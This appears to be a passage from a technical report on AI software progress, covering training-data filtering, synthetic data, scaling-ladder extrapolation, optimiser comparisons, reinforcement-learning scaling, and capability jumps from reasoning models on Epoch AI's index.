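Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether training data needs to be filtered at all. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2 percent of the text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, but only after many passes through the data. A model with 15 million parameters did worse on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change that.

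Mohri and colleagues then repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and one of the filters. The larger the sample, the more compute it took before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. For the full 240 trillion tokens, they predict that this would happen near 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, an increase of that size would take nearly five years.

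The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 25,000. One reason is that much of the junk had already been removed from Nemotron-CC, while Mohri and colleagues started with raw web text. Another is that their crossover requires a run large enough to use the whole pool. Both estimates are long extrapolations, in Mohri and colleagues' case to 24,000 times more text than they tested, so it remains unclear when filtering will stop helping. But both studies support filtering less strictly for larger runs, so a strict filter that greatly helps a small model could hurt a frontier model.

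The limited supply of text also pushes developers towards lighter filtering. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for the whole internet. DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in its pool. A model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Developers can repeat the data, but earlier research found diminishing returns after about four passes, and four passes over DCLM-Baseline would provide about 15 trillion tokens.

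The 12x gain from 2019 to 2025 can continue only so far, because most of the newer collections in that experiment were selected from the same Common Crawl, and better selection cannot create new text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, rather than by finding a small set of excellent pages. Further filtering therefore gains less once the bad text is gone.

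Models may still be able to get more from their existing training data. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) tested models that could look up passages from their training data while answering questions. On MMLU, this had the same effect as using 4.9 times more pre-training compute on average, but only 2.9 times more for the largest model. Searching for passages and reading them also adds compute to each answer, which offsets part of the gain.

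### Synthetic text and distillation

Developers can extend the supply of training data with synthetic text, meaning text written by a language model. The most common kind is rephrased text, where a model rewrites a web page in another form, such as an encyclopaedia article or a list of questions and answers.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on as much as 200 billion tokens. When there was plenty of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbook-style chapters that a model had written from scratch gave clearly worse results.

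The web text in this comparison was unfiltered. Rephrasing a messy page also cleans it, so a good filter may achieve part of the same 5x to 10x gain. A developer that already filters its data should expect a smaller gain from rephrasing.

Rewriting has its own cost, which Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included in the compute budget. For a new model with N parameters, D training tokens and a share R of rewritten text, they calculate

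C = 6ND + 4N_r·R·D

where N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriting model. That model spends about two operations per parameter on each token it reads and two on each token it writes. If both models are the same size and 32 percent of the text is rewritten, rewriting adds 21 percent to the cost of training. If the new model is ten times larger, it adds only 2 percent.

The best share of rewritten text therefore rises with the compute budget. Roberts and colleagues estimated it at under 10 percent for 3 × 10^18 FLOP and predicted 32 percent for 10^22. They then trained four models at 10^22 FLOP with different shares. The model with 32 percent had the lowest average error on general text, within 1.1 percent of the predicted error. For mathematics and code, the best share rose to 100 percent.

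The gain was again very uneven. The measure of error was bits per byte, which, like the loss, falls as predictions improve. Averaged over 16 kinds of text, it fell from 1.061 without rewrites to 0.983 with 32 percent rewrites. On code, it fell from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounted for a third of the total improvement, while on C4, a collection of ordinary English web pages, it did not improve.

Code probably improved so much because SmolLM2, the model that rewrote the web text, had trained on better code than that text contained. This is a form of distillation, since the new model learns from the rewrites what SmolLM2 learned from other data. The formula leaves out the compute used to train SmolLM2, about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 11 times the new model's budget. As with other distillation, the gain is therefore more useful for catching up with the best models than for surpassing them.

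There is some evidence that synthetic text can also help without a stronger teacher. The new model predicted 10 of the 16 kinds of text better than SmolLM2, though it was slightly worse on average. In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues had only 5 billion tokens of natural text. They trained a rewriting model on it, then trained new models of the same size on a mixture of the text and its rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, these models did better than the best model trained on natural text alone. Repeating the natural text began to hurt after three passes. Rewriting therefore made a small collection more useful for training, but nobody has shown the same for the trillions of tokens in a frontier run.

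Using a more capable model to write synthetic training data does not always produce better data. Kang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using a model larger than about 8 billion parameters to write the text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also found that the benefit stopped growing as the writing model became more capable, but that larger models gained more from training on the same synthetic text.

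Other experiments are less encouraging. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested a warm-up phase on artificial data before ordinary training. Earlier studies had reported gains from this, but at equal compute the warm-up never did better than more training on natural text, even when only 100 million tokens were available and had to be repeated. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), synthetic text worked better than simple repetition, and the benefit remained after fine-tuning. This is worthwhile for a developer who has run out of text, but the whole process used 5.0 times as much compute as repetition for a model with 400 million parameters and 2.6 times as much for one with 1.1 billion.

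### Expert-written tasks and reinforcement-learning environments

Much of the newest training data never appeared on the web. Companies pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write difficult questions and step-by-step solutions. They also build reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model attempts a task and a program checks the result. An environment might contain broken software and tests that pass once the model has fixed it. Others imitate a shopping website where the model has to find and order a particular product.

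Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have data-related costs in the billions of dollars, and Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion as of August 2025. This spending shows that companies expect substantial gains, but it doesn't measure them. Estimating a multiplier would require public experiments that swap one set of environments for another at fixed compute, as *DataComp-LM* did for web text.

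Epoch AI's indirect argument is that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 although training compute grew little. Better data can explain this more easily than methods that work better in larger runs. Better reinforcement-learning algorithms could also have contributed, but their effect is hard to separate from that of better data because each is of little use without the other.

Forethought argues that training data become harder to improve once skilled people can no longer demonstrate something better than the model produces. Developers would then have to create better examples than any that exist, which takes more thinking and compute. Progress would slow but not stop, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Forethought adds that data in many fields are already close to the level of human experts, so the effect may be small if progress in those fields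 has not slowed.

### Why data gains can come in steps

A developer usually adopts a new dataset or set of environments as a whole, so its effect appears all at once in the next model. When Li and colleagues tested four well-known public datasets, the scores ranged from 34.2 to 36.9. Their new classifier raised the score to 41.0 at the same model size and compute, a gain larger than the difference between the best and worst of the older datasets. That result followed months of work on examples and filters, but an outsider who saw only the published datasets would have seen a jump.

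The steps can be larger when new data cover a skill that was missing before. Suppose a company's training data include many finished spreadsheets but almost no record of how people build them. A few thousand demonstrations could make the model much better at building spreadsheets. More compute with the old data might never produce the same result, and then no finite compute multiplier would describe the gain. The same demonstrations might not change the model's score on a test of general knowledge, in which case their multiplier on that test would be 1.

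## Do small experiments predict large training runs?

Before putting a new method or dataset into an expensive training run, developers test it on small models and extrapolate from the results. They can forecast a large model's loss quite accurately if they train it with the same recipe as the small ones. Small tests predict the gain from a new recipe less reliably, and they often fail to predict scores on particular tasks.

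### How a scaling ladder works

Researchers call a series of similar models of increasing size a scaling ladder. To forecast a large run from one, a developer goes through these steps:

1. Choose several model sizes and keep the recipe the same, including the number of tokens per parameter.
2. At each size, try different settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates), and keep the best.
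3. Finish every run and record the loss on text that was not used in training.
4. Fit a curve such as L(C) = E + A/C^α, where C is compute and E is the floor.
5. Predict the loss of a somewhat larger model, then train that model to check the prediction.
6. Extend the curve, and the trends in the best settings, to the planned run.

If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so small models need little compute. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters takes 1 unit of compute. Models with 200, 400 and 800 million then take 4, 16 and 64 units, and a model with 12.8 billion takes 16,384. One run at each of the four small sizes takes a total of 0.5 percent of the large run's compute. Trying 20 settings at every size would raise that to 10 percent, so developers do most of their tuning on the smallest models.

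In the best-known success, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs with the same method.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how small the models on a ladder can be. Earlier work had found scaling laws unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and used the curves to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

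Small models need so much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher would therefore need about 28 random tries for a 90 percent chance of finding a good combination for the small model, and about 7 for the larger one. But each training run of the small model takes under an hour on one chip.

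Long extrapolations remain risky even with careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because the estimates of the loss floor varied widely. A small model's loss is far above the floor, so it gives little information about where the floor is.

Even an accurate forecast of loss may not be accurate enough to compare two recipes. Scaling curves are so flat that a developer could predict the loss of a large run to within 1 percent and still fail to distinguish a method with a multiplier of 1.2 from one that has no benefit. Some errors cancel when both recipes use the same text and model sizes, but an error in the estimated difference between their slopes has a larger effect the further the curves are extrapolated beyond the data.

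### Optimisers that lose their advantage

AdamW has long been the standard optimiser. Many newer optimisers have shown promising results at small scale, and papers on them commonly claim that they train models 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

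They tuned each optimiser separately, including AdamW. For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time, kept the best value, and repeated this until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. To calculate a speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimiser's loss. If an optimiser reaches a given loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3x.

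No optimiser gave a speed-up of more than 1.4x over well-tuned AdamW, and many of the claims of 2x relied on poorly tuned baselines. Many earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made training up to twice as fast, so a new optimiser could appear to double efficiency without beating a well-tuned AdamW.

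The remaining gains shrank as models grew. The best optimisers, including Muon and Soap, gave a speed-up of up to 1.4x at the smallest size and about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. These speed-ups are measured in tokens, and Muon and Soap also do up to 10 percent more computation per step, which could cancel most of a 1.1x gain. At the largest size, Muon averaged 67.0 percent on ten benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.2 percent, so Muon's lower loss brought no visible benefit. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

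That extrapolation needs to be tested at the larger size, especially since the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, chose a variant of Muon. The ranking also depended on the amount of text. Muon was generally the best with up to four times the usual number of tokens per parameter, but Soap and another optimiser, Kron, did better at eight times the usual number. Another team's benchmark from about the same time found that two other optimisers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, because they used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the other team's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000.

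Stopping tests early to save compute can also make the wrong optimiser look best. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and during that phase the loss curves of different optimisers can cross, sometimes more than once, so the one leading halfway through may finish behind.

### Extrapolating a shrinking gain

Consider a method with a compute multiplier of 1.4 on a small model and 1.1 on a model ten times larger. With text in proportion to model size, the larger test takes 100 times as much compute, say 10^20 FLOP instead of 10^18. The developer now wants to know the multiplier for a run of 10^23 FLOP, 1,000 times larger than the second test. Many curves fit both measurements exactly, including these four:

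| Fitted curve | Multiplier at 10^21 FLOP | At 10^22 | At 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain levels off after the second test | 1.10x | 1.10x | 1.10x |
| Gain above 1x halves with each tenfold rise in compute | 1.05x | 1.03x | 1.01x |
| Power law | 0.98x | 0.86x | 0.77x |
| Straight line against the logarithm of compute | 0.95x | 0.80x | 0.65x |

Two measurements cannot show whether the power law or the halving curve is right. The power law follows from the formula for scale-dependent gains if neither method's scaling curve has a floor. The halving curve describes a method that gradually stops helping, for example because it corrects a weakness that large models don't have.

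The planned run's effective compute could therefore be anywhere from 6.5 × 10^22 to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. At the low end, adopting the method would reduce the run's effective compute by 35 percent. A developer who had tested only the small model and assumed a constant gain would have expected 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the lowest forecast.

Measurement error widens the range further. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, an error of 0.25 percent in the loss changes the multiplier by about 5 percent. If the second measurement is off by that much in either direction, the power law's prediction for 10^23 FLOP can fall anywhere from 0.68x to 0.87x.

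A third test at 10^21 FLOP would take 1 percent of the planned run's compute. The four curves predict multipliers between 0.95x and 1.10x at that scale, so a precise measurement could rule out some of them, but the trend could still change between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP.

Lourie and colleagues compared Transformers that normalise before each layer, as is now standard, with Transformers that normalise after it. They fitted curves to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. When they estimated a separate floor for each design, the curves implied that normalising after each layer would perform better at sizes beyond those they had tested. When they used the same floor for both designs, normalising before each layer stayed ahead.

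They chose normalisation before each layer because it was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes they had tested. The field had settled on the same choice after nearly three years of research, but they already knew this. Their result therefore gives less reason for confidence about a new method, where a researcher would have to choose between two fits without knowing which was right.

Extrapolation can also miss gains that grow with compute, such as the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs. A developer who measured that advantage only in tiny models and assumed a constant multiplier would have greatly underestimated it in large ones.

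### Choosing between datasets

Developers often need to know only which of two options is better, and finding that out is easier than measuring the gain. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often results from small models correctly show which of two datasets is better. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the text. They counted a dataset as the better of a pair if it gave the higher average score on the ten OLMES tests at 1 billion parameters.

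Ranking the datasets by the scores of models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At the 100 tokens per parameter that the team used, the small model takes about one forty-fourth of the large model's compute. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong. The 80 percent figure counts all pairs equally, although a mistake between two nearly equal datasets does little harm. Still, a developer who makes five independent choices with this accuracy has only a 33 percent chance of getting all five right.

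None of the eight methods Magnusson and colleagues tried for fitting curves to several model sizes chose datasets better than a ranking at one size did for the same compute. In principle, a curve can show that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot. The researchers chose settings for each model size by rules of thumb, and because small models are so sensitive to their settings, more tuning might have made the curves more useful.

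Some tests were much more predictable than others. On ARC-Easy, which asks school science questions, small models could identify the better dataset with about 100,000 times less compute than the target run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they did little better than chance. Close comparisons are difficult even at the target size, because scores on most tests could vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

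A small model may fail nearly every programming problem whatever data it is trained on, so its score is almost useless for comparing datasets. But the probability it assigns to the correct solution can still rise when the data improve. Using that probability instead of the score raised the share of correct choices between datasets from near chance to about 80 percent on two coding benchmarks. The change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

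The target models used less than 10^21 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The 80 percent figure could be lower for a frontier run, because the best choice of data can change with scale. For example, in filtering experiments, larger models did better on more lightly filtered text.

### Scores on particular tasks

To forecast a benchmark score, researchers often predict the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the second step in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* by checking whether scores rose smoothly as loss fell on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores rose smoothly on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

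Small differences in the experiment could change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. One study showed no trend on BoolQ, probably because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset did better than models trained on C4 at the same loss when the team measured loss on C4's web pages. The order reversed when it measured loss on program code. A developer comparing datasets by loss could therefore choose a different one depending on the text used to measure it.

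These results come from only two collections of models, so the 39 percent figure is a rough guide to current practice. Better forecasting methods may make more tasks predictable.

If the training data stay the same, a developer often does not need to forecast individual scores. Lourie and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same capabilities, even if their architectures differ. A method that reaches a given loss with less compute should therefore also reach the corresponding capabilities with less compute, even if nobody can predict those capabilities. New data can change the relationship between loss and capabilities, so small experiments are better suited to testing methods than to testing data.

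### Reinforcement-learning runs

In reinforcement learning, developers usually track the share of problems a model solves, which cannot exceed 100 percent and often levels off earlier. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

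An invented example shows how the better method can look worse early on. Two methods start out solving 30 percent of the problems, and both have B = 2. Method X has a ceiling of 50 percent and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. Method Y has a ceiling of 60 percent but reaches half its gain only after 4,000 GPU-hours. After 2,000 GPU-hours, X solves 46 percent of the problems and Y solves 36 percent. After 16,000 GPU-hours, X solves 50 percent and Y solves 58 percent.

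Khatri and colleagues found such reversals in real training. Smaller batches looked better at first but had a lower ceiling. Allowing the model up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but eventually gave better results. The curves helped reveal these differences before the runs ended.

For their main test, the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest of the run. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours matched the results up to 45,000 hours. Three repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 2 percentage points in either direction, so smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

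Each forecast extends a run from its own earlier results, by a factor of less than three. The larger model needed its own curve, so the experiments do not show that a small model can predict a large one's ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also measured success on problems from the same collection as the training problems. According to their paper, compute for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, so doubling a run is only part of the increase between two generations.

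Testing one component at a time also gave misleading results here. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent in an early version of the recipe. In the finished recipe it made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped the larger one, so a developer who removed it after the smaller test would have lost that improvement.

### Discovering a method and confirming it

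Many important methods took little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and those for AdamW about 1.8 × 10^19. About half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine needed almost none because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing some of them still required many chips.

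Among the other innovations, the compute used in experiments grew 2.5x a year (95 percent interval 1.9x to 3.4x), while compute for the largest training runs grew 4x to 5x. If these figures are right, the gap between a typical published experiment and a frontier run has widened by a factor of 1.6 to 2 each year, so researchers have to extrapolate further than they used to.

Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced the methods, so the figures leave out failed ideas, unpublished work at companies and most later tests at larger scale. They show that researchers can often discover a useful method with little compute, but not that researchers could have predicted from the same small experiments how well the method would work in a frontier run.

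Picking the best small-scale results makes changes look better than they are. Suppose a team tests 50 changes that do nothing, and each measured multiplier has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percent. The best of the 50 will appear to have a multiplier of about 1.1. If the team tests only its best changes at larger scale, many will show smaller gains even if scale has no effect on how well they work.

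Alex Paino has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. The gains may shrink as models get larger, or they may never have been real. He gave no figures, so his remark does not show how often either happens.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by running larger tests before it trained GPT-4.5. According to Timewell, a Japanese website, these "derisking runs" began about a year before the main run. The team started from GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to be stable, and added new elements one at a time to check that each still helped as the runs grew.

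## Sudden gains in released systems

Outsiders usually learn of a software gain only when a company releases a model that uses it. Some of these gains have been abrupt. When the first reasoning models came out in late 2024, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose nearly as much in six months as it now rises in a year. Since then it has risen at an almost constant rate, although individual companies' scores and results on particular benchmarks still jump.

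### Reasoning models

OpenAI released early versions of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full model in December. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Rewarding correct answers makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of written reasoning that led to them. The trained model also makes better use of extra time, so its scores rise when it writes more before answering.

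In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pre-training compute this was worth, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve to the pre-training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier GPT models.
2. Pair a reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably grew out of, such as o1 with GPT-4o.
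3. Read off the curve how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that by the compute used for the ordinary model.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 had a compute multiplier of about 9 over GPT-4o. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x and centered on around 10x. Ho and Berg think that the reasoning models used less than 20 percent more training compute than their ordinary counterparts, so nearly all the gain came from the method.

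They call the estimates highly uncertain. Neither company has said exactly which model grew out of which, so they had to assume, for example, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The curve also overstates the benefit of compute, because later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, so the estimate for reasoning may be too low. The upper end of the estimate relies on a comparison with a model nobody could have built, because there is not enough text to train it.

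Ho and Berg could also separate the effect of training from that of thinking time, because users can switch extended thinking on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two contributed about equally, so if the total gain is 10x, each accounts for about 3.2x. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers.

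With extended thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens as it does with it off, and 20 to 60 times as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An invented example shows how these extra tokens can cancel the compute saved in training. A reasoning model with 100 billion parameters takes 10^25 FLOP to train and matches an ordinary model with 320 billion parameters that took 10^26 FLOP, a saving of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens per answer and the ordinary one 1,000, at two operations per parameter for each token, the reasoning model uses an extra 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP per answer. This cancels the saving after about 27 billion answers, which a service that gave a billion such answers a day would reach in under a month.

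*The Price of Progress* makes the same point about benchmarks in general, arguing that much of the recent progress on advanced tests required models that cost more to run.

Reasoning helped on most tests. Among the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had scores for both kinds of model, about 10 percent showed essentially no improvement, while most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. Ho and Berg found little benefit on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. They suspect that reasoning helps most when answers are easy to check. But reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, which calls for creative, open-ended answers, and beat GPT-4.5 there, even though GPT-4.5 probably had more training compute. Ho and Berg conclude that the gain on a given benchmark is hard to predict. Because benchmarks tend to consist of easily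 checked questions, the average gain may overstate the benefit for ordinary work.

### The record on Epoch AI's index

The ECI combines many benchmarks, which makes it a better place to look for a general jump. These are the record scores in Epoch AI's table of September 2026:

| Release | Model | ECI | Rise in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 |
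| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 |
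| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

The record rose 12.7 points between June and December 2024. Ordinary models had been improving by 6 points a year, so at that pace the rise would have taken about two years. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for reasoning models, it would have taken nearly 11 months.

A forecaster who extended the older trend would have missed o1 by a wide margin. Epoch AI's line for ordinary models gives 134.3 for mid-December 2024, with an upper limit of 139.2 for the next record. Epoch AI fitted this line with data up to February 2025, so a forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had less data.

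In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the new Bayesian model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The jump still starts at 130, because Epoch AI still sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. But o1's score of 142.7 comes from the older method. Scores also shift whenever Epoch AI adds data. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier edition and 153.1 in September. A shift of about a point would hardly affect a jump of 12.7 points.

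Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fix the two ends of the scale. o1's score was 63 percent of the way from the first to the second, though only 44 percent of the time between their releases had passed. With steady progress, o1 would have scored 138.7, which is 4 points lower than its actual score.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each one predicted later results. Two straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, fit best on the ECI, a mathematics index and METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time). Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster. When the first reasoning models came out, their ECI line was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning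 rate.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no other tools. But it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best.

Even the date of the change is unclear. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. In late 2024, companies were not only introducing reasoning models but also using more reinforcement learning in general and more compute per answer, so the jump should be attributed to all of these changes together.

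### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V3 on 26 December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with refined routing and a form of attention that needs less memory for long passages. For R1, DeepSeek added reinforcement learning and further training on worked examples.

The ECI scores of ordinary models and their reasoning counterparts show how large a jump this kind of training gave each company:

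| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Rise in ECI | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024), 129.4 | o1, 142.7 | 13.3 | 4 weeks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8 | 7.5 | 18 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 | 4 weeks |

All three companies gained more than a year's worth of progress at the older rate. This is better evidence for a real software gain than o1 alone, because a single company might just have had an unusually good model. The sizes of the gains are less reliable. Ho and Berg point out that DeepSeek distilled part of V3 from an early version of R1 that was built on the older model V2.5. Because V3 had already learned something from a reasoning model, the step from V3 to R1 looks smaller. The worked examples may not count as reasoning training, and if they don't, they make the step look larger.

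DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were catch-up progress in capability, and neither set a record. R1 came out five weeks after o1 and scored 3 points lower. Epoch AI's trend line for the leading reasoning models had reached R1's score in mid-November, so DeepSeek was about two months behind the trend. DeepSeek had also known since September that reasoning models worked.

Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 while using less training compute. This saving could still be progress at the frontier if the same methods would also have reduced the compute OpenAI needed to train a better model than o1. An analyst can't check this without knowing how much compute OpenAI used, and there is no good public figure for o1.

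### GPT-2 for $73

nanochat, the small open model that matches GPT-2 for about a six-hundredth of the cost, is a 2026 case in which anyone can inspect the code and the data. According to its developer, Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. nanochat takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73.

This 600-fold fall in cost combines two changes. The number of chip-hours dropped from 5,376 to 24, a factor of 224, and the price of a chip-hour dropped from $8 to about $3, a factor of 2.6. An H100 is faster than a TPU v3, so the drop in chip-hours reflects better chips as well as better software.

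Only two of the four factors in Byrnes's rough split in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are software progress, 5x for better learning methods and 8x for better data. The 2.5x for faster code means more FLOP from the same chips. Byrnes takes the 6x for cheaper hardware from a general trend of 30 percent a year in operations per dollar, not from comparing the two machines. He adds that newer chips may suit Transformers better in ways their peak speed does not show. He gives data the largest share because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu, which should help on knowledge tests.

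On Byrnes's figures, algorithms and data together cut the compute needed by a factor of 40, or 1.7x a year. The September 2026 experiment that combined recipes and datasets from different years found a lower joint rate of 1.57x a year, which would give about 24x over seven years. Its separate gains over six years, 12x for data and 3.7x for recipes, are close to his, but the combined gain was smaller than their product. If the true software gain for nanochat is also 24x, chips and faster code must account for 25x instead of 15x.

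The comparison has only two dates, 2019 and 2026, so the 600-fold fall could have come steadily or in a few large steps. It also measures only catch-up progress. Researchers could replace Byrnes's guesses with measurements by training nanochat on GPT-2's kind of data or with GPT-2's recipe.

### How uneven gains make a smooth total

After o1, no release up to June 2026 raised the record by more than 3.2 points. Epoch AI's trend line predicted a score of 165.3 for early September 2026, with a range of 162 to 171 for the next record. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI had fitted the line before it scored the model, so the trend has held in at least one real test.

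The line looks smooth partly because it starts with o1-mini, which had already raised the record by 6.6 points. This leaves out the first half of the 2024 jump. A forecaster can rely on such a line until the next change of that kind, but cannot use it to predict that change.

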